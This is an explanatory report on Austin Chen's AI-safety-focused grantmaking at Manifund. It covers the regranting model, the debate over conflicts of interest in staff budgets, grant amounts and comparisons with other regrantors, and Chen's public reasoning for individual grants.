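# Austin Chen's regranting at Manifund: AI safety grants, amounts and public reasoning

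## How Manifund's regranting works and why its staff have budgets

Austin Chen is a software entrepreneur who worked at Google and the start-up Streamlit before co-founding Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. He also co-founded Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, and is its chief executive. Manifund started in January 2023. Its legal entity, Manifold for Charity, is a US public charity, so American donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Most of the money Manifund moved in its first year went to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its early backers came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

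Regranting is one of Manifund's main programmes. A donor gives several individuals, whom Manifund calls regrantors, their own budgets, and each decides alone which projects to fund. Most regrantors work outside Manifund, often in AI research. Chen is on Manifund's team, and since 2023 he has made grants from a staff regranting budget, which is money that the team may give away.

### From donor to recipient

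Manifund's regranting model comes from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund distributed about $100 million in the six months its programme ran before FTX collapsed in late 2022. Chen had benefited from the programme, because an offer from a Future Fund regrantor started Manifold's first investment round. Manifund launched its own version in July 2023 with about $2 million to distribute. Unlike the Future Fund, it let anyone donate to regrantors' budgets, published every grant and used unpaid volunteers as regrantors.

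Donors give money to Manifold for Charity and can choose which regrantors will spend it. They can later increase the budgets of regrantors who do well. Large donors now also pay 5% towards running costs. Manifund prefers this fee to separate fundraising because if donors don't think the service is worth the fee, the team learns that it should stop.

The regrantor then looks for something to fund. Manifund expected most grants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient, and the regrantor could then write the proposal for the recipient. People seeking money can also respond to the open call, a standing invitation to post a public funding proposal that regrantors and ordinary donors can support, as on Kickstarter. Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, ordinary donors can give only to proposals already on the site. The regrantor decides the amount without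 a committee vote and publishes a written reason for it.

Formally this is only a recommendation. The recipient signs an agreement to spend the money on charitable purposes, stay out of election campaigns and allow no improper private benefit. In nearly all cases the recipient also promises not to lobby. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, and they may veto it for any reason. In an early version of its rules, Manifund promised to "strongly defer" to regrantors' judgement; by March 2025 it expected to "often defer". Manifund also tightened its rule on regrantors who fund their own projects. It had generally allowed this with extra scrutiny, but later allowed it only "in certain circumstances" and generally barred regrantors from paying their own salaries.

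Once staff approve the grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. For its 2025 programme it advertised less than a week between a recommendation and money in the bank. The donor and the regrantor can now be the same person. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asked employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

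Under its transparency policy, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the size of the grant and the regrantor's reasons. It advises people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders. The policy's stated aims are public feedback, accountability and a visible track record for each regrantor. In the comments on the launch post, Chen wrote that almost no information would be private in an ideal world, though he put the chance of a change of course within a year at perhaps 30%. One commenter thought some grants, such as those for medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that the policy exposes applicants with unusual names more, because anyone who searches for the name will find the application. One of the regrantors at launch used a pseudonym, "Qualy the Lightbulb", and someone asked Manifund how that fitted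 its principles.

### The two tiers of 2023

In May 2023 Chen's team met an anonymous donor, whom they call "D", who had liked the Future Fund's system and wanted to give $1.5 million through regrantors D would choose. D nominated five people, each with a maximum budget of about $400,000. In its review of 2023, Manifund described them as well credentialed and mostly too busy to do much active grantmaking.

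Manifund thought five regrantors were too few for lively discussion, so it chose eleven more and gave them about $50,000 each. It looked for unconventional candidates for this tier, many of whom had made few grants or none. The team called this "hits-based delegating", meaning that most bets may achieve little but a few good ones make up for the rest. Manifund expected some of the eleven to be inactive or withdraw, and set aside $400,000 for the whole tier, less than their combined budgets. Chen and his colleague Rachel Weinberg, who wrote most of the site's code, were in this tier.

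Manifund paid for the smaller budgets from a different source, mainly a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other funders. *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 for Manifold Markets, with Manifold for Charity as the receiving charity. In a comment on the charity's finances, Chen put its share at a third, or about $400,000, with no restrictions on its use. He intended to keep another $500,000, which the FTX Future Fund had given for a different programme, out of the regranting budgets.

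### The dispute over the staff budgets

Chen gave himself and Weinberg budgets so that they would use their own product, a practice software companies call dogfooding. He argued that they needed first-hand experience of making grants to build a good tool for regrantors. He also wanted to learn how the whole process feels to an applicant, including how fast the answers come and how much feedback there is.

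On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, an anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker and appeared to owe her budget to her closeness to Chen. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before, and he acknowledged a potential conflict of interest. He wrote that he had first hired her on a six-week contract after consulting the charity's board of advisers and Scott Alexander, the blogger for whose grant round the pair built the original site. One reader took this to mean that the board had approved the arrangement, but Chen described consulting them about hiring her and did not claim that the consultation had covered the $50,000.

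He had a better answer on experience. The programme was meant to let people without a track record build one at small stakes, and Manifund also applied that policy to outsiders in the same tier.

Another commenter thought that, regardless of the personal tie, it was a mistake for the people behind Manifund to choose themselves as regrantors. Chen replied that staff make the grants by default at every EA grantmaking organisation. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a regrantor at Manifund decides alone. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same field, members score applications and fund those with a high enough average, according to another participant who had worked with it. As the critic also pointed out, donors to an ordinary fund know that they are paying for its staff's judgement, whereas Manifund had presented itself as a way to delegate to other people. The critic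 saw no problem if the donors also thought of the team as grantmakers.

Manifund replied that it had told its primary donor, D, in advance. Another commenter, not fully satisfied with Chen's explanation, had already suggested that only the anonymous donor had standing to object. But the smaller budgets came mainly from the SFF grant, not from D, and D's knowledge of the plan isn't evidence that SFF's funders knew of it. Manifund didn't need anyone's permission, because the recipient of an unrestricted grant decides how to use it.

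Readers also questioned the size of the budgets. One asked whether $50, or fake money in a test account, would work just as well. Another replied that nobody learns to make consequential decisions with $50, but had some sympathy for the argument that $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough. Chen disagreed, writing that $10,000 pays for one or two months of a person's salary, "like... a single regrant". A critic countered that he could make each grant a fifth of the size. The critic also asked what it implied for Manifold, where users bet with play money, if people behave realistically only with real money.

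The best reply to that question came from a reader who had applied for grants elsewhere. The reader argued that applicants will answer questions and take calls for a funder with $50,000 to give, but if the money is imaginary they are doing the funder a favour, and their answers may change. This rules out the $50 budget and the fake one, but a real $10,000 would have avoided the same problem. Manifund was inviting proposals from $1,000 upwards. Chen's later grants also weaken his claim. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public dashboard for the programme, lists all but three of his grants between April 2025 and June 2026 at about $5,000 or less. A budget of $10,000 would have paid for several of those.

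Weinberg conceded more than Chen did. She had been uncomfortable with the idea of having a budget and had at first told him she did not want one. She agreed that it looked bad, and that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker in another setting. But she thought the decision was right on balance, because making grants had changed how she built the site. Her examples were the questions that prompt regrantors when they write up a grant, the display of projects that need more money, the way applicants specify funding targets, and many small things that had been awkward or broken. She had also gained a clearer sense of what it is like to look for opportunities and choose an amount in public.

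These changes are specific and came within a few weeks, so hers is the strongest evidence for dogfooding in the exchange. That evidence applies less directly to Chen. In Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, submitted to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, the pair said Weinberg did more of the coding while Chen handled marketing, fundraising and communications.

Her other argument was that without her budget the $50,000 would have sat in a bank account. Chen's newsletter *what we're funding (week 1)* (2023), published a week after the launch, suggests that an outside regrantor could have used it. By then fifteen people had applied to become regrantors. Manifund had taken on two and shortlisted four more, and Chen was thinking about how to raise money for their budgets. He also mentioned that Weinberg might pass part of what remained of the $50,000 to someone else.

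Chen was impatient with arguments about how things looked. He invited critics to judge Weinberg's grants, the site and her code, and to apply for a budget themselves if they thought they could do better. One critic replied that the quality of the code was irrelevant to whether she should have $50,000 to give away. Good grants would resolve the worry about her competence, but they would not show that the team had weighed its own members against other candidates, and nothing Chen wrote in the thread suggests that it had.

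### Grantmaker and gatekeeper

Most of the thread was about Weinberg, but Chen's own position raises a wider problem because he gives away money from one budget while running the organisation that oversees all the others. Manifund selects most regrantors and can top up their budgets. It can also reject their recommendations. At the end of 2023, D's regrantors offered more money than the pool could cover, and Manifund's staff rejected two grants they would otherwise have approved.

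Chen also raises the money. Manifund refers donors interested in regranting to him, and in July 2023 he applied unsuccessfully to another funder, Lightspeed Grants, for $500,000. He planned to spend about 60% on new regrantors, 30% on more money for good existing ones and 10% on operations, including the team's salaries. By the end of that year Manifund considered fundraising for its regrantors the main constraint on the programme, so any unrestricted money that the staff gave away themselves could have gone to the regrantors instead.

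The two roles can meet in a single decision. In 2025 Chen wrote about AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, "Excited to approve this project, and contribute a bit of funding myself!" One advantage is that someone who screens every proposal sees projects that a busy outsider would miss. Chen spent half of his 2023 budget on applicants from the open call, when other regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. But Manifund had only two staff in 2023, Chen and Weinberg, so each had only one colleague who could check the grants they recommended. Chen was also one of the charity's three board members.

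A separate evaluator would have helped. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a 2023 request to the large foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed hiring a full-time grantmaker to evaluate grants and assess regrantors, but that request also failed. When Manifund announced its first ten regrantors for 2025, each with at least $100,000, it named no staff and said it mostly avoided inviting existing grantmakers. Chen still kept making grants alongside them, three years after he had justified his budget as a way to test a new website.

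## What the grant records show: amounts, causes and comparison with other regrantors

Between April 2025 and June 2026, only one Manifund regrantor made more grants than Chen, but ten gave more money. About three-fifths of the money he gave in that period went to AI safety, a much larger share than in 2023.

### The 2023 budget

According to Manifund's review of the year, Chen spent half of his $50,000 budget on four applicants from the open call: Lantern Bioworks, Sophia Pung, Neuronpedia and Holly Elmore.

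Most of this money went to Lantern, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified mouth bacterium that prevents cavities. Manifund invested $40,000 in it through the budgets of Chen and another regrantor, Isaak Freeman, using a SAFE, a contract that gives the investor shares when the company later raises money. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a newsletter from that summer, reports that the two split the sum but does not give each man's share. If "half" of Chen's budget means $25,000, the other three grants leave between $19,000 and $22,000 for Lantern, which fits an even split. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes a general policy of returning the proceeds of such deals to the regrantor's account.

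The other amounts were small. Manifund lists $2,500 for Neuronpedia, then an online game about the inner workings of language models, and $500 for Pung, who was developing an app for a solar energy project in Africa. Vik Gupta, who was building a robotic limb, also received $500 from Chen.

Elmore was organising a public campaign for a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems. She asked Manifund for $85,000 to cover six months of salary, travel and events. Manifund's *Ways to give* puts her total at $5,310 and lists Chen and Joel Becker as the regrantors. Becker gave $2,500, so Chen gave at most about $2,810, and less if small donors contributed.

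Chen also initiated a $10,000 retroactive grant to Karl Yang for starting VaccinateCA, a volunteer effort that helped Californians find COVID-19 vaccines. This brings his traceable 2023 spending to about $36,000, of which Lantern and VaccinateCA make up roughly four-fifths. At most $5,300, or about 15%, went to AI safety, a figure that counts Elmore's campaign as AI safety and assumes Chen gave her the maximum.

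Chen's grants differed from those of the programme he ran. Of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023, $1.57 million went to technical AI safety, much of it in grants several times the size of Chen's entire budget. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor with a large budget, gave $400,000 for computing and other costs of alignment research under Ethan Perez. He gave $200,000 at first and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing the team's progress.

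Manifund's first report lists $310,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, mainly from the regrantors Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch. *Ways to give* lists $339,000 for the same project, and Manifund's 2026 fundraising post lists $335,000. According to the post, the regrantors made their payments between August and December 2023, so the first report was probably too early to include all of them.

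### The gap before the 2025 cycle

Chen's 2024 grants are much harder to reconstruct because Manifund's review stops at the end of 2023 and its 2025 cycle starts in April 2025. Neither shows what he gave in the fifteen months between, or when he began to put most of his money into AI safety. Regranting continued in 2024, when Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda, two regrantors from the AI safety field, each received a deposit of $250,000.

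### Thirty grants in the 2025 cycle

Manifund's dashboard lists 146 grants worth about $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle. Chen made 30 of them, a fifth of the grants, but they totaled about $91,650, less than 5% of the money. His median grant was about $2,500 and his largest was $10,000. The dashboard rounds most grants to the nearest thousand (a $6,500 grant by Kidd appears as $7,000), so these amounts are approximate and Chen's total could be off by a few thousand dollars.

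Fourteen of the 30 grants, worth about $55,000, are for AI safety under a fairly broad definition that covers research on risks from AI, tools for that research, and efforts to train people or inform the public. The two that fit this definition least well are Agent Island, a simulated environment where AI agents cooperate and fight, and a grant for an independent experimenter's "model tinkering". Without them, the total is $50,000.

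Two other grants concern AI but not clearly AI safety: $750 for LLMMatrix, a test of how well language models forecast, and $500 for a tool that detects AI output. Three more could arguably help AI safety indirectly: $10,000 for the Civitech Incubator, $3,000 for aCFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, and $3,000 for Integral Altruism. Nothing in the titles of these three supports counting them as AI safety grants. Including all five would bring the AI safety total to about $72,000.

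The table gives the fourteen AI safety grants. "Listed first" means the regrantor whose payment appears earliest for that project in the cycle.

| Project | Chen's grant | Other regrantors in the cycle | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $10,000, June 2025 | Nanda $60,000 | Nanda |
| AI Digest | $10,000, June 2025 | Becker $71,700; Thomas Larsen $10,000; Nanda $5,000 | Nanda |
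| AI 2027 team (forecasting and policy research) | $5,000, May 2025 | Kidd $5,000; Nanda $5,000 | Kidd |
| Coordinal Research (speeding up safety research) | $5,000, April 2025 | Kidd $10,000 | Chen |
| Safe AI Germany | $5,000, March 2026 | None | Chen |
| Feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI | $3,000, August 2025 | Gavin Leech $97,000 | Leech |
| *Out of This Box*, an AI safety musical | $3,000, April 2025 | Kidd $6,500 | Chen |
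| Model tinkering by "thebes" | $3,000, November 2025 | Becker $17,500 | Becker |
| Isolating knowledge of weapons of mass destruction in language models | $3,000, December 2025 | Abramovitch $24,000; Kidd $2,500 | Abramovitch |
| Agent Island | $2,000, February 2026 | Kidd $3,000 | Chen |
| TransformerLens (software for studying models' inner workings) | $2,000, August 2025 | Nanda $13,000; Kidd $3,000 | Nanda |
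| AI safety TikTok channel | $2,000, August 2025 | Nanda $8,000; Kidd $1,000 | Chen |
| Split Personality Training | $1,000, May 2025 | Marius Hobbhahn $2,000 | Chen |
| Systems that "give a damn" | $1,000, August 2025 | Nanda $10,500 | Chen |

Safe AI Germany is the only one of these projects that no other regrantor supported during the cycle. Chen gave about $50,000 to the other thirteen, while his fellow regrantors gave about $355,000, roughly seven times as much. He was not the largest backer among the regrantors for any of the thirteen, though he gave the AI 2027 team the same amount as Kidd and Nanda.

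Chen's payment appears first on six of the thirteen shared projects. This is weak evidence that he found them before the others did, because the dashboard gives only the month of each grant and the order within a month is unreliable. Becker's two payments to "thebes" appear in one order on the dashboard and in the opposite order on his profile. For the film, one of Leech's payments is listed before Chen's, yet Chen described his $3,000 as "a small initial offer".

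Chen and the regrantor closest to him in time gave in different months for only two projects. He funded Agent Island in February 2026, three months before Kidd, and TransformerLens in August 2025, a month after Kidd and Nanda. Even if he had clearly given first, that would not show that he brought the others in.

Outside AI safety, Chen made sixteen grants worth about $36,650 in total, and fourteen of them had no other regrantor in the cycle. The exceptions were LLMMatrix, which Kidd also funded, and a $500 contribution to an experiment on reducing people's need for sleep.

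The causes varied. After Civitech, the largest grants were $5,000 for work on eligibility for organ donation and $5,000 for Calibration City, a site that measures the accuracy of prediction markets. He gave another $2,000 for simpler prediction market interfaces, bringing his total for prediction markets, the field of his own company, Manifold, to $7,000. Five grants for animals totalled $2,900, including two payments to an animal advocacy centre in the Bay Area and $400 towards ending the killing of male chicks in Asia-Pacific countries. He also gave $3,000 to Coursetexts, an education project, and $1,000 to vibecamp, a festival.

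### Compared with Nanda, Kidd and Becker

The three regrantors who gave the most money in the cycle all work in AI safety. Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies how neural networks work internally. Kidd runs MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. Becker worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*.

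Manifund's profile pages for Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Joel Becker give exact amounts. Chen's figures in the table below are rounded and come from the dashboard.

| Regrantor | Grants in the cycle | Total | Median grant | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Chen | 30 | about $91,650 | about $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $213,329 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $447,823 | $7,950 | $200,000 |
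| Joel Becker | 11 | $350,180 | $31,700 | $99,980 |

Nanda's largest grant was more than twice the sum of Chen's 30 grants. It went to Forethought, which researches how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Becker concentrated his money further, giving Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, about $150,000 in two payments and AI Digest $71,700 in four. Counting each payment as a separate grant therefore understates how much he gave each group.

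Kidd is the closest match to Chen. He also made many small grants, including some of a few hundred dollars for a student's conference travel. But Kidd gave $10,000 or more eleven times, while Chen did so three times, and almost all of Kidd's grants concern AI. Chen is less unusual compared with the whole group, which includes others who also funded work outside AI. Abramovitch funded videos about free speech in Britain, and Leech funded research on how science works.

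Part of the difference in totals comes from the budgets. Becker's account received $100,000 at first and four more deposits during the cycle, for a total of $350,000, almost exactly what he gave away. By January 2026 Manifund's regrantor page listed thirteen people with budgets between $100,000 and $350,000, and Chen was not among them. Chen spent about $92,000, so his budget was at least that much. This is close to the $100,000 minimum for outside regrantors, so he may have started with a similar budget and split it into much smaller grants. He would have needed a much larger budget to make a grant like Nanda's to Forethought.

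The dashboard lists no grants for the cycle from three of the first ten regrantors, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, despite their big budgets.

### What the ledger leaves out

The dashboard omits some payments, such as a mid-cycle payment of $1,500 for an interpretability workshop that appears on Nanda's profile. Chen has also directed money outside his 30 grants. In 2026 he recommended $1,600 on Manifund, through two funding channels called Sunlight and Community Choice, for an attempt to build a company that an AI system would own and run.

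As head of Manifund, Chen also shared in decisions about much larger sums. In 2023 the two-person team lent $300,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and another $300,000 to AltX, a trading firm belonging to Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors. Manifund reported a good return on both loans. Each loan was six times Chen's personal regranting budget for that year, so his regranting record covers only a small part of his influence over charitable money.

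A grant list also credits the funder, who may not have found the project. In 2023, Becker recommended a biosecurity project to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks. He had a conflict of interest and contributed nothing himself. Kleinwaks gave about $41,700, and the ledger records only her grant. Weinberg's support for Developmental Interpretability, a research project, had a similar effect. She offered to add 10% to whatever other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted, then became the project's main funder with $100,000.

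Chen had similar opportunities to prompt grants. His 2023 newsletters publicised projects that still needed money, and one issue listed five of them with the amounts they wanted. If a reader then funded one, the ledger would show the reader's donation but not Chen's role in it. Manifund also expects regrantors to offer feedback, introductions and mentorship, and it argues that their public endorsements help recipients raise money elsewhere. For grants of $500 or $1,000, that help could easily be worth more than the cash, but it could also be worth nothing, and we can't tell which from the size of the grant.

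The ledger's largest omission is the proposals Chen read and turned down or left to another regrantor because they were outside his expertise. Applicants posted 150 projects to the open call in 2023, and Chen and Weinberg had to screen them all. Without a record of the projects he passed over, nobody can calculate how selective he was or compare those projects with the ones he funded.

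## How Chen explained his AI safety grants

Chen usually explained a grant in a short comment on the project's page. Most comments were about the people involved and what they had already made. He wrote less about how the project would reduce risks from AI, and he seldom explained why he chose the amount.

### Neuronpedia

In July 2023 Neuronpedia was an online game built by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Players tried to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2, a small language model, responded to. Chen gave Lin a retroactive grant of $2,500.

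In his comments on the Manifund project later titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen first discussed the website, because web apps were among the things he felt most confident judging. He liked the animations and thought the design made a complicated idea easy to follow. Lin had also built a working demo before asking for money and had a long record of releasing apps. Chen wanted him and others like him to work on software that would help AI go well.

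But Chen didn't know whether the game was fun enough to spread, and he had "an even weaker sense" of whether it would help technical safety research. A Manifund volunteer, Anton Makiievskyi, had already asked why the AI couldn't explain the neurons itself. Lin answered that the existing explanations came from GPT-4 but weren't very good, and that he was no expert in the field. Chen invited Manifund's technical regrantors to comment. The one regrantor who joined the discussion afterwards, Joel Becker, asked only how another grant would change the amount Lin needed.

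Chen estimated that three or four weeks of engineering of this quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000. By that estimate, his $2,500 grant was between an eighth and a quarter of the market price, but this doesn't explain why he chose $2,500 rather than $1,000 or $5,000. He later called this one of his most prescient grants. If so, he was more right about Lin than about the product, since Lin soon dropped the game and turned the site into a research tool.

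Chen gave similar reasons for rewarding VaccinateCA, the vaccine-finding project. In Manifund's newsletter he praised its volunteers for moving very quickly and for helping people directly instead of doing research or education. They used technology that could serve millions, but were also willing to phone pharmacies one by one. He contrasted their approach with typical EA projects and wanted people to know that Manifund would fund more work like it.

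### Holly Elmore's campaign for a pause

Elmore had left her job at the research organisation Rethink Priorities to start the campaign, and had no product to show. Elmore (2023) argued that AI safety groups depended too much on the goodwill of AI companies. Some people had told her they were afraid the companies would stop cooperating if upset. She thought public pressure would strengthen the groups' position, just as she believed outspoken organisations like PETA had helped quieter negotiations over farm animals.

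The proposal also raised a legal problem, because a US charity like Manifund may spend only a limited part of its money on lobbying. Elmore worried that her plan was out of scope, and on 7 July 2023 she edited the proposal to include only activities that such a charity could fund. Even then, she warned that some of them might count towards Manifund's lobbying limit. Chen told newsletter readers that the team was still working out how much it could pay for, and pointed them to Elmore's separate GoFundMe appeal.

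Chen wrote in Manifund's newsletter that she had a "stellar track record" at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's effective altruism group, and "a killer blog". Elsewhere he cited the GoFundMe appeal as a sign of the entrepreneurial spirit a movement organiser needs.

A commenter on the EA Forum who described himself as a fan of Elmore called this "hagiography". He thought her published work at Rethink Priorities was typical, doubted that Chen knew her work at Harvard, and thought that launching a GoFundMe was almost no evidence of future success. Another reader found the comment needlessly aggressive, since the newsletter was obviously meant to show everyone in their best light. The critic replied that the newsletter was also used to ask readers for money, and that one-sided requests for funding made him uncomfortable.

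Chen asked what the disagreement amounted to in practice. He predicted that, a year after funding Elmore, he would be happy to have done so. The critic said he objected to how Chen had presented the evidence, not to the prediction. He expected Elmore mostly to fail, because most advocacy does, but he also expected Chen to still think the grant had been reasonable. Chen called the objection "a really weird nitpick". He said "stellar" was his subjective view and he wouldn't change anything in his summary.

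Elmore partly sided with the critic. She was proud of her work at Rethink Priorities but didn't think it had been unusually impactful, and she expected her manager to agree. She had worked on wild animal welfare and had lost confidence that much could be done about it. She didn't think Chen had done anything wrong by praising her, but thought it important to question such praise when money was involved.

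The critic had the better argument. Chen's prediction didn't answer him, because a grant can be a good bet even if the grantmaker exaggerates the recipient's record. Elmore's own proposal was also more informative than Chen's summary. She listed projects at Harvard that had fizzled out, described her PhD thesis as a "minimal dissertation" and named her lack of expertise in machine learning as her main weakness. Another reader pointed out that donors have less reason to rely on Manifund's descriptions if they can't tell how much is hype.

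### Software, writing and film

Chen gave AI Digest $10,000 in June 2025, and his reasons were similar to those for supporting Neuronpedia. In the comments on Manifund's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, he described Sage, the charity that runs AI Digest, as one of the few EA or AI safety organisations able to "ship great software products". He had been a fan since Fatebook, Sage's tool for recording predictions. He also liked the Agent Village, where AI agents work together on open-ended goals in public, because it showed what AI could do in "a fun, wholesome way". His one reservation was that the team was still looking for product-market fit, meaning a product that a large audience clearly wants. He didn't explain the amount, a small fraction of the $800,000 that AI Digest wanted for another year at its current size.

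Chen gave the same amount to a fellowship at *Asterisk*, a magazine whose editors wanted to train people who knew about AI but weren't comfortable writing in public. He wrote on Manifund that almost every piece in the magazine impressed him. He thought AI was a large enough subject for many more good blogs, and that producing writers mattered at least as much as producing articles. Manifund, his own organisation, had struggled to find people who could write clearly about the projects it funded, so it might gain from the fellowship. He mentioned no doubts, and hoped that others would contribute and that Manifund could help *Asterisk* find more varied funding.

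Chen was much more critical of the film about humans gradually losing power to AI. In *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, Salaba asked for $100,000 to $200,000 to develop a script, a test video and a production plan. Chen offered $2,500, which Manifund's dashboard rounds up to $3,000. He was impressed by Salaba's earlier work for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and hoped that generative AI would make good cinematography cheaper. He also thought the AI safety field relied heavily on essays, while the general public mostly watches videos.

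Then he listed his reasons for not giving more. Video projects had been popular on Manifund, so he expected other donors to be interested, and he wasn't an expert on video. Patel's ordinary podcasts seemed to have a larger audience than the AI-generated documentaries. The film would cost about $2 million to produce, and this first round would pay only for a demo. Chen also asked who would receive any profits. Salaba replied that the profits would probably go back to other funders and projects or pay for further campaigning, but that he would decide only at the end of the development phase.

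### The AI 2027 team, Safe AI Germany and Coordinal

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how AI might surpass humans within a few years, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project. Chen found an early version a bit disappointing, with "too many cooks in the kitchen" in the writing and design, but he thought the team had fixed this by the launch. He cited the improvement, the scenario's wide readership and the team's accomplishments as reasons to support it.

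Chen also advised the AI 2027 team, which already had plenty of researchers, that it might gain more from people who could produce material for a wide audience. He wanted it to turn its role-playing exercise for policymakers, which needed an expert in the room, into an online or board game. Vollmer replied in *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* that the team was already considering this. Vollmer was seeking at least $1.9 million, and Chen gave $5,000 as "a show of support". Chen expected large funders to provide most of the money but thought independent donations were useful because they made the team less dependent on a few sources.

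Safe AI Germany, which recruits and trains Germans for AI safety work, was new and had few results to show when Chen supported it. He wrote on Manifund that he hadn't spoken with its founder, Jessica Pu Wang. He supported it because her record seemed solid to him, he knew a couple of the people involved, and a range of people had posted in support.

The last of these is weaker evidence than it looks. Several supporters knew the German field well and, unlike Chen, had talked to Wang, but one wasn't independent, having volunteered as a speaker and mentor for the project. Their number may also have reflected how actively Wang had sought support, though Chen could reasonably count that in favour of someone who wanted to build a community.

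When Chen approved the project, he lowered its minimum funding target from $50,000 to $5,000 at Wang's request. His own $5,000 was therefore enough to meet the minimum, so it mattered more than a small contribution to a large appeal usually does.

Chen called his payments to Safe AI Germany and the AI 2027 team personal donations, but Manifund's dashboard lists both as regrants. He may have meant only that he made the choice himself. Neel Nanda described his $5,000 for the AI 2027 team in similarly personal terms, as a way to "put my money where my mouth is", and the dashboard lists that as a regrant too. But if Chen used his own money, the dashboard overstates his spending from the staff budget by about $10,000.

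Chen also gave $5,000 to Coordinal Research, which was building AI tools to speed up safety research. The founders' proposal on Manifund has the features he praised elsewhere. They already had working prototypes, and a small grant would mostly pay for the computing needed to improve them. At roughly $100 per research task, $5,000 would cover about fifty tasks. These features may explain the grant, but that is an inference from the proposal, and Chen did not give them as reasons.

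### Is there a pattern?

Chen preferred people who had already made something. Lin, Sage, *Asterisk*, Salaba and the AI 2027 team had each completed work that he could judge himself. For Elmore and Wang, he relied on their earlier careers and other people's opinions, and his reasons were weaker.

His liking for software and media also shows in the amounts. Eight of the fourteen AI safety grants he made in the 2025 cycle, totaling about $37,000 of the $55,000, went to software or to media such as the film, the musical and the TikTok channel. Software was his own profession, and he has also started Surplus, an incubator for EA and AI safety software projects. He announced it in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, alongside a conversation with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong.

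Chen was early to some of these projects but not all. Going by the order of comments on Manifund, which shows the newest first, he committed money to the *Asterisk* fellowship before Nanda and to the film before Gavin Leech. The dashboard's order is different. He funded the AI 2027 team after Nanda, commenting on its page to agree with something Nanda had written, and AI Digest after Nanda and Thomas Larsen. His grants left room for other funders in all four cases, but any small grant to a project seeking millions does that. He presented his money as a start for others to build on only for *Asterisk* and the film.

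There is less evidence that he deferred to others on technical questions. He asked for technical opinions on Neuronpedia but made the grant without waiting for them. Most of his later choices needed little technical judgement. Two that did were a project to isolate knowledge of weapons of mass destruction in language models and a training method called Split Personality Training. In both cases another regrantor gave more than he did, which is consistent with deference but could also be due to his smaller budget.

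### Personal ties

Chen disclosed a conflict of interest most fully in 2026, when he recommended $1,500 through Sunlight for Rachel Shu's AI-run company project. He wrote on Manifund that he had worked closely with her when she was director of Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, and she had been his housemate for some time.

He had become interested in such companies and was waiting to see whether Delaware would pass a law about them. A prediction market put the chance at about 20% by July 2027, though he noted that few people were trading on it. Until then, he wanted people to try what existing law allowed. He was less interested than Shu in a demonstration of alarming capabilities and wanted to see whether an AI could run a profitable business. He chose an amount that would bring the project close to its minimum funding goal and leave a small gap for others to fill.

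Chen didn't explain what Sunlight was or whose money it distributed, so there is no basis for counting the $1,500 as part of the staff regranting budget.

He also disclosed an institutional tie when he approved a later grant to PauseAI US, the organisation Elmore went on to lead. In the comments on Manifund's *PauseAI US 2025 through Q2*, he noted that Manifund was the group's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received donations on the group's behalf. But his write-ups had no regular section for conflicts of interest, so when he didn't mention one, readers couldn't tell whether he had considered if he had any.

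Other regrantors disclosed conflicts more systematically, but not always fully. Leech noted that he had worked with Salaba on Patel's podcast, and Becker noted that he was friends with two of Sage's founders. Larsen wrote that he had no conflicts over AI Digest, but two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, were advisers to AI Digest, and Lifland had co-founded Sage. Larsen may have thought these ties too weak to matter, but naming them would have let readers judge for themselves.

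### Compared with Kidd, Nanda and Hume

Ryan Kidd's write-ups can be much more thorough than Chen's. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and divided his explanation into points in favour, reservations, how he chose the amount, and conflicts of interest.

Kidd argued that PIBBSS supported speculative research that might become critical if more conventional approaches to AI safety failed. He compared it with MATS, his own training programme, which he thought was too short to develop people who connect theory with experiments. He named three researchers whose work supported his case. But he worried that PIBBSS was moving towards more fashionable topics, and he hadn't examined how it selected applicants. He gave the minimum the project needed so that other donors would have time to consider it, and said his money probably made less difference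 there than it would at a smaller organisation.

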